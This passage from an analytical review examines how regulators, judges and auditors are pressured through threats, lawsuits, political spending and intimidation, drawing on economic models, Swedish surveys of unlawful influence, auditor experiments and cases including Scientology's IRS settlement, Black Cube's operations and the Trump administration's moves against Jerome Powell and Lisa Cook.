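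Experience is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. Commissioners who serve longer have more time to learn how to run a review, which could explain the results even if they don't fear criticism. Leaver answers that reviews dropped soon after states shortened commissioners' terms, when sitting commissioners still had all their experience but could expect to need a new job sooner. This is persuasive if the shorter terms applied to people already in office. If they applied only to new appointees, neither explanation predicts an immediate drop. She acknowledges that a cleaner test would be to follow individual commissioners and compare those with the same experience but different amounts of time left in office.

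*Squawking & Capture*, from the Cicero Institute, a think tank, criticizes the published paper for testing only a narrow kind of capture, in which firms pay for generosity and reputation plays no part. Large companies can also lobby, litigate and influence a commissioner's later career. If a commissioner wants to impress the regulated company itself, the capture and reputation explanations overlap. The critique suggests testing whether term length matters more for large utilities, but notes that the result would still be ambiguous because large firms have more of every kind of influence. Comparing states by how closely newspapers cover commission hearings might be more useful, because a company needs an audience to embarrass a commissioner but not to bribe her.

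Leaver also accepts that her data cannot distinguish commissioners who would never take a bribe from those whom companies could have bribed but found cheaper to pressure. If many were bribable, measures that target only criticism could push companies back towards bribes.

The averages also don't show what happened to any one commissioner. If an extra year in office means about six more reviews for every 100 companies, most companies get the same treatment either way, and the figures don't show which ones would be treated differently. The yearbooks don't distinguish a commissioner who dropped a review after a private threat from one who saw no need for a review.

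Even so, the results are a reason to be careful with short terms, which governments often adopt to prevent capture. After the governor of Italy's central bank was accused in 2005 of insider trading and abuse of office, ministers proposed limiting the post to five years. Leaver warns that the limit could make governors more anxious to avoid criticism from banks. A short fixed term could likewise make an auditor worry more about what her next employer will hear.

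She stops short of recommending jobs for life, because the best term length is unclear if officials respond to both bribes and criticism. She suggests subsidising consumer groups so they can publicise decisions that were wrongly lenient, and using independent audits that report good decisions as well as bad ones. She also thinks older career civil servants may resist this pressure better than mid-career professionals, who have more reputation to lose among their peers.

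Public pressure can also work against the companies. *Oust the Louse*, a study of why utility commissioners leave office, finds that ousting them appears to lower later electricity prices. Their successors may have kept prices down for fear of being ousted too. Alternatively, commissioners may lose their posts when prices are unusually high, and some of those prices might have fallen anyway.

### Showing a readiness to fight

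A company can also frighten a regulator with the prospect of a long political fight. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that companies spend money on politics partly to show that they are willing to fight. An agency that penalises a company may have to defend the decision to politicians, and it cannot easily tell in advance which companies would force it to do so. Political spending helps to identify them because it is expensive, and a company unwilling to fight has less reason to pay for it.

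Their model predicts that large donors will obey the rules less than small donors, yet the agency will monitor large donors less. It also predicts that companies with problems the public can already see will cut their political spending, presumably because an agency can hardly ignore a problem everyone knows about, even if the company is ready to fight.

They tested these predictions on 63 privately operated nuclear power plants, using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection data and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They report strong evidence for the prediction about donors and monitoring and qualified support for the one about visible problems.

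The link between spending and lighter monitoring is consistent with regulators fearing a fight, but it would also appear if the money bought political support. *Power Play*, a study of electric utilities, treats campaign contributions as implicit bribes to state politicians, who then use their control over regulators to help the donor. An inspector may be equally lenient whether she fears a fight or a politician has told her agency to go easy.

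Lighter monitoring might also be sensible if the large donors ran safer plants. The model assumes that they don't, but this is hard to check from inspection records, because inspectors who visit less often find fewer breaches.

The prediction about visible problems distinguishes these explanations better. A company that spends to buy protection should spend more when it is in public trouble, but Gordon and Hafer expect companies in that position to spend less. The evidence for lower spending is qualified, so their study makes the signalling explanation more plausible without ruling out the purchase of favours.

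Companies may also spend to counter pressure from others. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* examined US electric utilities' campaign contributions to state politicians from 1999 to 2010. Utilities gave more as opposition in regulatory hearings grew, and the effect was stronger when regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment. This suggests that companies see such regulators as easier to sway, which is consistent with Leaver's idea, though companies might also expect these regulators to give way to opponents.

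### Later studies

*Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* has a stronger design because it uses close elections to study how the US Environmental Protection Agency enforces the Clean Air Act. Luck plays a large part in a close result, so companies connected to a narrow winner should otherwise resemble companies connected to a narrow loser. The finance scholar Amanda Heitz and her co-authors analysed nearly 40 years of the agency's activity, according to *New study shows politically connected firms receive preferential treatment from EPA*, from Tulane's Freeman School of Business.

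The study found no difference between connected companies and others in regulated emissions or in how often the agency investigated, but connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties. Since emissions were similar, it is unlikely that connected companies were treated leniently because they were cleaner. The leniency came after the investigation, when officials decided how to respond to their findings, whereas at the nuclear plants large donors received less monitoring.

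The gap was larger for companies connected to politicians who could influence the regulators. This suggests that political power over the agency matters, but it doesn't show how politicians used that power. An official might drop a penalty because she fears for her agency's budget, or because a senator's office asked politely.

*Influence by Intimidation* deals with threats more directly. In its model, a company lobbies to show a regulator that it could sustain a campaign that would hurt her, and she judges how serious the company is by how much effort it puts in. The study reports two effects consistent with this model: a "chilling" effect, in which lobbying stops plans at an early stage, and a "retreating" effect, in which opposition leads regulators to withdraw published proposals.

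A withdrawn proposal leaves a public record, while a plan that an agency drops early may leave little trace. But companies also lobby against flawed proposals, so a regulator who withdraws one may have been persuaded rather than frightened. The study is also about rule-writing, and an inspector deciding whether to report a breach may respond differently.

None of these studies measures what happens to enforcement after someone sues, investigates or smears an official. A researcher who followed only the victims might wrongly conclude that attacks don't work. In the bribe-and-threat model, attacks fall on officials who refused to give way, so the victims would tend to be unusually stubborn and might carry on as before. It would be better to follow colleagues who saw the attack and were handling similar cases, and to compare them with officials elsewhere who had not heard about it.

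## Surveys of officials and experiments with auditors

Surveys can ask officials directly whether anyone has pressured them and whether they gave way, whereas the studies of rate reviews and inspections had to infer fear from regulators' decisions. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå), a government agency, has done such surveys since 2005, when its researchers coined the term "unlawful influence" for harassment, threats, violence, vandalism and corruption. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Defining unlawful influence* defines the term in public administration as an outsider's attempt to make an official neglect her duties or perform them incorrectly, sometimes by pressuring her family.

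### How many officials face pressure

*Unlawful influence on public agency personnel* (Skinnari, Hurve and Jonsson, 2017) describes Brå's largest survey, whose results first came out in 2016. The survey went to lay judges and to every civil servant at fourteen Swedish organisations, including the police, the courts, customs and the migration agency. About 45,500 people replied. *Att förebygga och hantera påverkansförsök* (Jonsson, Hurve and Skinnari, 2017), a handbook based on the survey and 140 interviews, reports that in most of the organisations 30–50% of officials had experienced unlawful influence.

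That range combines everything from slander to bribes. An earlier, smaller survey, *Exertion an unlawful influence on public servants* (Wallström, Skinnari and Korsell, 2005), separates them better. It received 4,538 replies from eight groups of officials. Between January 2004 and the summer of 2005, 12% had faced serious harassment, serious threats or violence. The share ranged from 3.2% at the tax administration to 20% at the enforcement agency, which collects debts. Over the same period, 5.7% had received an improper offer, usually a meal, an object or a purchase on good terms.

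These figures don't show that threats are twice as common as bribes. The researchers counted only serious harassment and threats, but for bribes they could measure only the less serious kind, which they call "everyday corruption". Nobody knows how the two would compare on the same scale.

Serious harassment fell mainly on enforcement officers, prosecutors and judges, while bribes were offered mostly to coastguards, customs officers and police, who often work in the field without a superior nearby. A bribe is easier to hide on a quayside than in a courtroom, so this pattern fits the idea from the formal models that people use whichever method is easier.

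The later survey counted milder incidents and covered more agencies, so the rise from 12% to 30–50% does not show that pressure tripled in ten years. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Unlawful influence in the Swedish justice sector* says only that the level seemed to have increased, and stresses the large differences between agencies.

Regulators seem to be among the more exposed groups. For *Trakasserier, hot och våld* (2022), Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, asked government agencies about harassment, threats and violence against their staff. More than half said their employees were harassed at least once a year. The most affected agencies included those that supervise others, investigate crimes or decide on permits and grants.

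### Who applies the pressure

In the 2005 survey, most of the people who put pressure on officials were private individuals. The officials described them as dogmatic, mentally ill, desperate, addicted or criminal. Groups, such as organised criminals, accounted for a quarter of the incidents. Companies appear in the survey's summary mainly as a source of improper offers.

The Swedish figures are therefore better evidence about angry debtors and gangs than about a bank that wants its supervisor to drop a case. A bank has lawyers, press officers and a reputation to protect, and would probably choose other methods. The surveys may also miss a company's involvement if the company works through an investigator or a friendly journalist, because officials can only report the person they saw.

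Organised criminals are a closer comparison. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers, they often know the law well enough to avoid prosecution and have detailed information about the officials they want to influence. They let officials notice that someone is watching them, hold them personally responsible for decisions and attack their private lives. In Riksrevisionen's survey, 13% of the incidents involved perpetrators with ties to organised crime. The food agency's inspectors, who do ordinary regulatory work, were among the main targets of these perpetrators' more systematic pressure.

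Brå's *Undue influence by criminal and extremist groups* (2025) describes a collective "intimidation capital" that can let such groups achieve with a hint what would otherwise take an open threat or an assault. This is much like the reputation for toughness in Dal Bó and colleagues' model, although Brå studied criminals and extremists, not companies.

### Whether officials gave way

Of the officials who had faced serious harassment in the 2005 survey, 26% had considered changing jobs, 20% had hesitated over a measure or decision, and 18% had avoided an area or task. Only 6% said it had affected their behaviour or decisions enough to call their work into question. The figures for threats and violence were similar. If the 6% applied to all of the 12% of respondents who had faced serious harassment, threats or violence, about 33 of the 4,538 respondents (0.7%) admitted to giving way.

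The larger survey had similar results. Riksrevisionen reports that 10–20% of those whom someone had tried to influence had at some point hesitated or avoided a situation as a result. Few said these attempts had affected their decisions in a questionable way.

Hesitation may be harmless if the official still does her duty, as when a prosecutor worries for a week and then brings the charge. Avoiding a task is more serious, particularly if no colleague takes it on. Jonsson and colleagues list wrong decisions, superficial inspections and queue-jumping among the results of successful pressure. They use "self-censorship" to mean passive or incorrect work caused by fear of such pressure, which can happen before anyone has made a threat.

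Riksrevisionen cites a 2021 survey in which the police asked their own staff about this. Of all respondents, including those nobody had targeted, 6% said that they avoided a task or performed it incorrectly because they worried about what might happen to them. This is far higher than the 0.7% from 2005, but the question was broader, since it included avoiding a task, and police work is more dangerous than most.

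Wallström and colleagues also asked officials what they thought the pressure was for. Among all respondents, 8.2% had faced an attempt to make them act, or not act, to someone's advantage, and 4.3% had faced revenge for something already done (some reported both). The figures are consistent with the bribe-and-threat model, in which threats outnumber punishments. But much of the revenge may have come from angry people who had never demanded anything.

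The same researchers think agencies have underestimated harassment compared with threats and violence, because it is harder to identify. Officials were less likely to report it to a superior, and courts were less likely to convict anyone of it.

| Type of incident | Officials who told a superior | Convictions among incidents reported to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harassment | 59% | 20% |
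| Serious threats | 68% | 39% |
| Violence | 72% | 47% |

### Where a threat of exposure would appear

None of these figures is a count of exposure threats. Brå's definitions put slander and subtle threats under "harassment", and extortion under "threats", together with threats of violence. If a man told an inspector that he would send photographs to her husband unless she closed a case, she would probably report a threat, which would be counted in the same category as a death threat. If he only hinted at the photographs, it would count as harassment, along with nuisance telephone calls.

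In the examples from 2005, people collected material on officials and used it. They photographed officials, studied them and their relatives, made false allegations and published information about them on the internet. The summary gives no indication of how often someone offered to keep quiet in return for a decision.

Other questionnaires mix the categories further. The police question about avoided tasks covered violence, threats, harassment, slander and having someone gather information about the respondent. Akavia's *Hot, våld och trakasserier mot medarbetare i medborgarnas tjänst*, a 2021 survey by a Swedish union whose members include lawyers and economists, found that one in four respondents had faced pressure in the past two years. That figure includes violence, vandalism and attempted bribes.

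When a survey counts threats of violence and threats of exposure together, it is harder to tell what an agency should do about them. Better locks and a guard at reception help against violence but not against someone who holds an embarrassing document. A useful questionnaire would have separate questions about what harm the person threatened, what they wanted and what the official then did.

Brå's 2016 survey was also limited to pressure from outside customers and clients. It did not cover a minister's threat to end a regulator's career, or a superior's order to drop a case at a company's request. Threats to a career usually come from ministers and superiors, so the survey probably missed many such threats.

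### Who answers, and what they admit

Akavia's response rate was 23%. If one in four respondents had faced pressure, the true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents had faced it, to 83%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. Brå's *Politikernas trygghetsundersökning 2025* (2025), a survey of elected representatives, had a higher response rate, with about 7,500 participants out of 13,300. It found that 25.4% of participants had faced threats, harassment, violence, vandalism or theft in 2024, and the same calculation gives a range of 14% to 58%.

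Non-response probably makes surveys about threats overstate how common pressure is, because people with a bad experience to report have more reason to take part. It probably also hides cases in which the pressure worked, because an official who gave in to blackmail has a strong reason not to respond, even anonymously.

Surveys of current staff also leave out people who have resigned. The Nordic Council of Ministers reports that police employees whom someone had tried to influence commonly changed or left their jobs. If the worst pressure drives people out, these surveys will underestimate it.

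Brå's definition depends on what the official believed the other person was trying to do. This is reasonable, because the harm comes from what she believes, but it can lead to both overcounting and undercounting. A tax inspector may think a man who shouts at her is trying to influence her when he is only angry. Sweden's parliamentary ombudsman has complained that prison staff sometimes record prisoners' legitimate complaints as unlawful influence. But a police audit in 2019 found that officers had come to see subtle threats as a normal part of the job, so they may not think to mention them in a survey.

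It is harder to admit that a threat changed a decision than to admit having received one. According to Riksrevisionen, Brå itself warned that the question is sensitive and that victims may not want to admit the influence to the researchers or even to themselves. The 6% from 2005 is therefore best read as a minimum, since some of the other 94% may have been influenced without admitting it.

Surveys can find cases that are missing from official records. A Swedish police study estimated that 62% of those who had faced unlawful influence did not report it. Some thought such influence was part of the job, some expected nothing to come of a report, and some feared that reporting would make things worse. An official with a secret also has reason to stay silent, because an investigation might reveal it.

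Trends are also hard to interpret. Between 2013 and 2024, reported threats against Swedish officials rose from about 5,500 to 6,500 a year, while reported violence fell from about 4,600 to 3,600. Many officials believe that harassment has increased, but they may have become quicker to recognise it. Brå found no overall trend in victimisation of elected representatives over the past decade, though it was higher in election years and had increased on social media.

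### Orders to internal auditors

An internal auditor works for the organisation she audits, so the people whose conduct she questions may control her pay and promotion. Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller studied this kind of pressure in *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. They surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit departments in North America.

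In their survey, 55% of respondents said they had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 17% said it had happened three times or more. About half had been told to stay away from a high-risk area. Almost a third had been ordered to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody else.

The 55% figure is much higher than most of the Swedish figures, but it covers anything that had ever happened to these auditors, whereas the 2005 survey covered about eighteen months. It also counts instructions rather than threats. An instruction from a chief executive can carry an unspoken threat of dismissal, or it can reflect an honest belief that the auditor has made a mistake. The answers on high-risk areas are more worrying than those on changed findings, because an executive who keeps an auditor out of an area has no findings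 there to disagree with yet.

### Experiments with practising auditors

Experimenters can give similar auditors the same accounts and vary only the pressure. A typical task involves an adjustment, a correction that the auditor asks the client to make. In *The Effects of Prior Auditor Involvement and Client Pressure on Proposed Audit Adjustments* (2011), Richard Hatfield, Scott Jackson and Scott Vandervelde found that practising auditors proposed smaller adjustments when the client pushed harder. The pressure was ordinary insistence, with no threat of exposure.

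Allen Blay's *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process* (2005) separates the fear of losing a client from the fear of a lawsuit, which surveys often combine. Participants judged whether a struggling client was likely to survive. Those with a strong reason to fear losing the client saw the evidence as more favourable and were more likely to suggest the clean report the client wanted. Those who faced a high risk of a lawsuit saw the evidence as less favourable and leaned towards a warning.

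Fear of a lawsuit made auditors stricter here because the potential plaintiffs were people who might lose money by trusting a clean report. A client that threatens to sue over a critical report would pressure the auditor to be more lenient. A survey question about whether "legal threats" influence auditors would not distinguish between these effects.

Blay found that the pressure changed how auditors read the evidence as well as what they reported. This is also a problem for the surveys, because an auditor who has come to believe the client's version can truthfully say that nobody made her change her opinion.

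Pressure from a superior is closer to a threat to the auditor's career. In *The Impact of Commitment and Moral Reasoning on Auditors' Responses to Social Influence Pressure* (2001), Alan Lord and Todd DeZoort asked auditors at an international accounting firm to evaluate an account balance that was materially wrong. Inappropriate instructions from a superior made them more willing to approve it. The client's wishes may therefore reach a junior auditor through her own firm, and a survey about outside pressure would miss them.

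The stakes in all three experiments were mild. Participants lost no income by resisting an imaginary client, so the experiments probably understate how far a serious threat would move them. But participants also risked nothing by giving way, whereas a real auditor who approves false accounts could lose her licence, and colleagues may review her work before it goes out. Without those safeguards, participants could have given way more readily than they would in practice.

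Threats of exposure are probably harder to study than other threats, because the harm is personal and researchers cannot ethically threaten to reveal a participant's secrets. They could instead describe an auditor with a damaging secret and ask practising auditors what a colleague in her position would do. Varying only the threat (exposure, dismissal or loss of the client) would at least let researchers compare the three without asking anyone to confess.

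## Documented cases of pressure on officials, judges and auditors

Surveys count incidents but seldom reveal who wanted what from whom. Court files, parliamentary records and news investigations give names and dates, so readers can check whether anyone linked a harm to a particular official act.

### The Church of Scientology and the US tax agency

The Church of Scientology wanted the tax exemption that the United States gives to churches. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, first revoked a Scientology exemption in 1967. Sappell and Welkos (1990) report in *The Battle with the I.R.S* that the agency accused Scientology organisations of operating as businesses and enriching private individuals. The courts backed the agency every time, but in October 1993 the IRS exempted every Scientology organisation in the country. Douglas Frantz, who investigated the reversal for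 the *New York Times* in 1997, wrote that it shocked tax experts and saved the church tens of millions of dollars.

Before its settlement with the IRS, the Church of Scientology used private investigators against tax officials and filed thousands of lawsuits against the agency and its officials. The settlement's terms stayed secret for about four years. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scientology Agreement With IRS Comes to Light* (1998), the church paid $12.5 million to clear any estate, income and payroll taxes it might have owed from before 1993. It also agreed to drop the lawsuits and set up a committee of church officials to monitor its compliance with tax law.

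The link between the lawsuits and the exemption is therefore proved, but such a link is normal when two sides settle. If the suits had merit, the agency was reducing a real legal risk. If the church filed them mainly to wear officials down, the agency granted the exemption to be left alone. The second explanation is more plausible because the agency had a record of winning on the exemption itself, though the suits may have raised other issues.

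The link between the investigators and the exemption is only an inference. Proving it would require evidence that someone offered to stop the investigations, or to keep quiet about the findings, in return for the ruling. It would also help to know whether the people who approved the settlement knew that investigators were looking into their colleagues.

The agency's explanation is known mostly second-hand. Sheldon Cohen, who was commissioner in 1967 and was surprised by the reversal, said IRS officials now believed nobody was profiting from the church, because it had persuaded them that it no longer shared money with the family of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard. This explanation answers the agency's original objection. Another former commissioner, Donald Alexander, said he hoped the agency had not given in to intimidation, by which he meant telephone calls at two in the morning. Neither man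 was running the agency in 1993, so neither could say from experience why it changed its position.

The Church of Scientology saw itself as the victim. In its application for the exemption, it complained that criminal investigators in Los Angeles and "hardliners" at the agency's head office had sabotaged earlier negotiations. If officials were acting in bad faith, looking into their conduct was partly legitimate scrutiny, but that would not justify looking into their private lives.

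### Black Cube and Laura Codruța Kövesi

In 2016 Laura Codruța Kövesi headed Romania's National Anticorruption Directorate, which prosecutes corrupt politicians and officials. Employees of Black Cube, an Israeli private intelligence firm, looked for ways to damage her.

Romanian prosecutors say the client was Daniel Dragomir, a former officer of the country's domestic intelligence service. They believe he wanted to denigrate people he blamed, according to Romania Insider's *Israeli citizen gets probation after pleading guilty in espionage case in Romania*. The same outlet's *Former Romanian intelligence officer sent to court in "Black Cube" case* (2020) lists Kövesi, President Klaus Iohannis and the head of the intelligence service among those he allegedly tried to compromise.

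David Geclowicz, a Black Cube employee, reportedly admitted targeting three people close to Kövesi, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli accused of spying convicted of 'harassing' Romanian official* (2016). Targeting an official's friends can expose her even if she is careful with her own messages. Geclowicz's offences included the unauthorised transfer of data, and prosecutors later charged Dragomir with inciting others to break into a computer system.

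The authorities prosecuted the operation soon after it happened. Geclowicz received a suspended sentence of two years and eight months in November 2016, and a colleague, Ron Weiner, also pleaded guilty and received probation. Black Cube's co-founders, Dan Zorella and Avi Yanus, and another employee later reached a plea deal. A Bucharest court gave each of the three a suspended sentence of two years and eleven months for trying to intimidate Kövesi, according to The Times of Israel's *3 Israelis from Black Cube intel firm given suspended sentence in Romania*. None of the three was in Romania for the case.

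Their pleas are good evidence that the operation took place, but weaker evidence about Dragomir, who had not agreed to them. The claims about his role rest on the prosecutors' indictment. He fled Romania in June 2020, just before a court sentenced him to prison in a different case.

Nobody is reported to have made a conditional demand of Kövesi, such as offering to keep material about her private if she dropped an investigation. Someone who wants to disgrace a prosecutor has no reason to make such an offer. A demand might have followed if the operatives had found something useful, but they were arrested first. Romanian courts could still punish the operation because breaking into accounts and forming a criminal group are offences even without a demand.

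### The same firm and Frank Newbould

A year later Black Cube approached a Canadian judge, this time on behalf of Catalyst Capital, an investment firm that had lost in his court. Catalyst had sued a rival, West Face, over the purchase of the mobile phone company Wind. Justice Frank Newbould dismissed all of Catalyst's claims in August 2016. He also made findings about the credibility of Catalyst's witnesses, including its head, Newton Glassman, according to *Litigating with Catalyst Capital*, West Face's own archive of the dispute. Catalyst appealed.

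Newbould retired in June 2017 and became an arbitrator. On 13 September a Black Cube operative met him while posing as a possible client. According to the Ontario judgments quoted in Civil Litigation Brief (2025), the operatives hoped to get evidence that he was biased against Catalyst or Glassman or held antisemitic views, which would earn Black Cube a bonus of US$75,000 "per item".

The court of appeal rejected Catalyst's appeal in February 2018, and nobody ever filed the transcript of the sting meeting in court. In 2021 one Ontario judge called the firm's conduct "an affront to justice". Another, Justice Boswell, found that the suspicions about Newbould were unfounded and that the investigators had run the sting without instructions from Catalyst's lawyers, according to a summary of his ruling by the Toronto law firm Lenczner Slaght (2021).

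That finding does not settle what Catalyst itself knew. Documents in a later case alleged that Glassman had personally devised a bonus scheme worth up to US$11 million, according to The Globe and Mail's *Ontario judge dismisses Catalyst Capital's lawsuits*. The allegation and the finding could both be true, because a client can promise bonuses without its lawyers ordering the work. Yanus described the job more neutrally, saying that an unnamed client hired the firm to gather intelligence about misconduct, fraud and bias in the Wind deal and the legal proceedings, according to CTech's *Black Cube Testimony Describes Undercover Employee's Recording of Former Judge*.

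There was no conditional demand here either. Newbould had left the bench and could not change his ruling, so Catalyst had nothing to gain by threatening him. The intended audience was the court of appeal, which ought to hear evidence that a trial judge was biased. The aim was therefore closer to scrutiny than it is when someone digs up an affair.

The method is harder to defend, because an operative who earns a bonus for each damaging remark has a reason to steer the conversation until he gets one and to leave out what came before it. The case could also influence other judges. A judge about to rule against a wealthy company now knows that a losing party may pay strangers to befriend her after she retires. It is not known whether any judge has ruled differently for that reason.

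### South Africa's state auditors

The Auditor-General of South Africa audits the country's government bodies, including its municipalities. Only 33 of 257 municipalities received a clean audit for 2016–17, so many local officials had reason to fear the report. In December 2017, a parliamentary committee condemned threats against staff who had been auditing the 2016–17 accounts.

The aim of the threats is clearer here than in the Black Cube cases. Kimi Makwetu, then the Auditor-General, said in June 2019 that some municipalities had pressured his teams to change their conclusions. The municipalities wanted to avoid a bad audit result or the disclosure of irregular spending, according to Politicsweb's *Makwetu* (2019). He also described a hostile atmosphere in which municipalities questioned the auditors' motives.

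The methods ranged from bribes to violence. City Press' *Death threats force state auditors out of Durban* covers a 2018 episode. Fin24 (2019) reports that people representing municipalities bribed and intimidated audit staff between August and November 2019, much as the bribe-and-threat model would predict. None of these accounts describes a threat to reveal an auditor's secrets.

In October 2018 an attacker shot a member of the team auditing Emfuleni, south of Johannesburg, at a guesthouse and stole two laptops and a telephone. Makwetu wrote at the time that nobody knew whether the shooting had anything to do with the audit, according to Business Day (2018), so it may not belong among the threats. It could have been an ordinary armed robbery, since laptops are worth stealing for their own sake.

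Makwetu withdrew the Emfuleni team, and in November 2019 he withdrew another from the Nelson Mandela metropolitan municipality. He also took the problem to Parliament, where members called for police investigations. Withdrawal protects the auditors but interrupts the audit, and someone with something to hide may want that delay.

According to Makwetu's office, labour unrest and employees who expected to lose their bonuses after a bad audit had made intimidation worse (Parliament of South Africa, 2019). Because the municipalities did not act as a single body, a mayor may truthfully deny ordering a threat that came from someone in the finance department. Some of the arguments over findings were probably legitimate, since auditors make mistakes and a municipality is entitled to point them out.

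According to Makwetu, auditors did face demands to change their conclusions, but his account is not a court finding and describes the pressure only in general terms. The link between any single threat and such a demand usually has to be inferred. This is easier for auditors than for most officials, because the only thing a municipality badly wants from an audit team is a favourable report. The purpose of a threat made during an audit is therefore fairly clear even if the caller doesn't mention the report.

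### The criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, sets interest rates and supervises banks. The president may remove its governors only "for cause". President Donald Trump spent years demanding lower rates. In 2025 and 2026 his administration pursued two of the people who voted on rates, and described both efforts as law enforcement. This makes the demand harder to identify, because an honest prosecutor also threatens people with serious harm.

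The inquiry into Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, concerned the renovation of its headquarters. In June 2025 he told a Senate committee that the project included no VIP dining room, roof gardens, beehives or new water features. His critics said this contradicted plans from 2021. Powell replied that the Fed had dropped some of those features and that others had been misdescribed. Reason's *By Dropping Her Criminal Probe of Jerome Powell* (2026) reports that the supposed garden terrace was a ground-level lawn on top of a car park.

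The following month William Pulte, a Trump appointee who ran the federal housing finance regulator, asked Congress to investigate Powell and suggested the matter could justify removing him. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, opened a criminal investigation that November. Her office then served the bank with two grand jury subpoenas, orders to hand over evidence to a jury that decides in secret whether to bring charges.

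Powell published a statement on 11 January 2026 describing the subpoenas as retaliation, and the bank asked a court to cancel them. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did so in March. His opinion, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, tests whether the "sole or dominant purpose" of the subpoenas was improper, which allows for a prosecutor having more than one motive.

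Boasberg inferred the purpose of the investigation from the circumstances, as he had no letter or recording in which anyone offered to end it in return for a rate cut. Trump and his deputies had attacked Powell at least 100 times, and Trump had said that he might "have to force something" if the Federal Reserve did not lower rates. Prosecutors had recently indicted other people the president had publicly told them to pursue. Most of this evidence concerned Trump's motives rather than Pirro's. Boasberg connected the two by pointing out that Trump had appointed Pirro and could dismiss her, and that a prosecutor in the neighbouring district had lost his post after refusing to charge the president's opponents.

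The government's reasons for suspicion were weak. It said the renovation had gone far over budget, which raised "the specter of fraud", and that Powell's testimony contained possible discrepancies, which it did not identify. Boasberg noted that buildings often go over budget and that the bank's inspector general had audited this one without raising concerns about fraud. He also invited prosecutors to show him further evidence privately, without revealing it to the bank, but they declined. Their refusal is probably the most damaging fact in the opinion, because the usual excuse for a vague answer is that the investigation must be protected.

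Prosecutors rejected the finding. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In Re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, they gave the judge a detailed timeline meant to show legitimate suspicion. Pirro had also said publicly that the bank ignored her office's attempts to discuss the matter, leaving her no choice but to use subpoenas. In April, Boasberg refused to change his ruling, finding a "total lack of a good-faith basis to suspect a crime", as quoted in JURIST's *US federal judge will not reconsider quashed subpoenas*.

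Pirro closed the investigation on 24 April but said she would restart it if the facts justified that. She had reasons besides the ruling, including that Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, was blocking Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice for the next chair, until the inquiry ended. In October Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department was not reopening the case (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*). Bloomberg reported that he did not rule out a further look at how the bank had overseen the project.

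A trial judge has inferred that Powell was being pressed to lower rates or resign, or else face a criminal investigation. This is one judge's inference, but the evidence for it is strong. The pressure also seems to have backfired. Powell apparently decided to stay on as an ordinary governor after his term as chair ended, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), and so denied Trump a vacant seat.

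### The mortgage allegations against Lisa Cook

Lisa Cook, another governor, faces a threat to her job. In August 2025 Pulte accused her of claiming two properties, in Michigan and Georgia, as her main home on mortgage applications in 2021, before she joined the bank. A false claim of this kind can get a borrower a better rate. Trump announced on social media that he was dismissing her for "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct".

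Cook denies wrongdoing and had not been charged with a crime when the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. Her lawyers say that she described one of the properties as a holiday home and that the administration quoted selectively from her documents. They also point to reports that Blanche and four members of Trump's cabinet had submitted similar applications without anyone accusing them of fraud.

She sued and kept her post during the case. The trial judge thought conduct from before she took office could not, by itself, be a lawful reason to remove her. The Supreme Court ruled for her by five votes to four on narrower grounds (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The Court held that the president owed her notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. It also said that whether a cause is lawful depends partly on how serious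 the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties.

The justices did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud. Chief Justice John Roberts called it an "open question what precisely happened", a remark quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Federal Reserve governor*. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, thought the alleged fraud was reason enough to dismiss her.

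In October 2026 Trump created a three-member committee of inquiry, which included his economic adviser Kevin Hassett, to give Cook the hearing she had missed. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, objected that Hassett had already made up his mind, and that Cook would have to hand over her documents at once but would not see the government's until a week before the hearing. The administration warned that the committee might hold it against her if she did not attend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Lowell answered in November that she would not attend what he called "a façade". A German investor page, *Fed-Gouverneurin Lisa Cook* (2026), gives the date of the hearing as 14 December.

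Trump says that someone who has committed wrongdoing should not be making decisions vital to the country. Cook calls the allegations a "manufactured pretext" and says he wants to remove her because she would not give in to pressure over interest rates. Both could be partly right, since a true allegation can still be used as leverage.

The conditional demand is less clear in Cook's case than in Powell's. Nobody is known to have offered to drop the allegations if Cook voted for lower rates. Trump made them public at the start, so he could not offer to keep them secret in exchange for her vote, though the threat of dismissal remained. No court has found that he meant to influence her vote.

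The best available test is Elhauge's, which is whether the government would have acted anyway. If the same documents would have led it to pursue a governor who supported rate cuts, this is law enforcement, however harsh. The comparison with the cabinet members suggests that the government would not have done so, but Cook's own lawyers made that comparison, and mortgage files that look alike can differ in ways that matter. The timing also suggests pressure, because Trump was complaining about interest rates when he moved against her.

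Whatever the purpose, Cook has not given way. In October 2026 she and one other member voted to raise rates immediately, while the other ten voted to leave them unchanged. The following month she called for further increases.

### Why most known cases are failures

Threats fail in most of these cases. However, as the bribe-and-threat model implied, refusals are more likely than concessions to become public, so the known cases overrepresent failed threats.

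A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose companies threaten 100 officials and 80 give in. Half of the 20 failed threats become public, but only one in forty of the successful ones does, so the public hears about ten failures and two successes. Threats then appear to succeed one time in six, when the true rate is four in five.

The true ratio can be recovered if the chances of discovery are known:

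successes ÷ failures = (known successes ÷ known failures) × (chance of discovering a failure ÷ chance of discovering a success)

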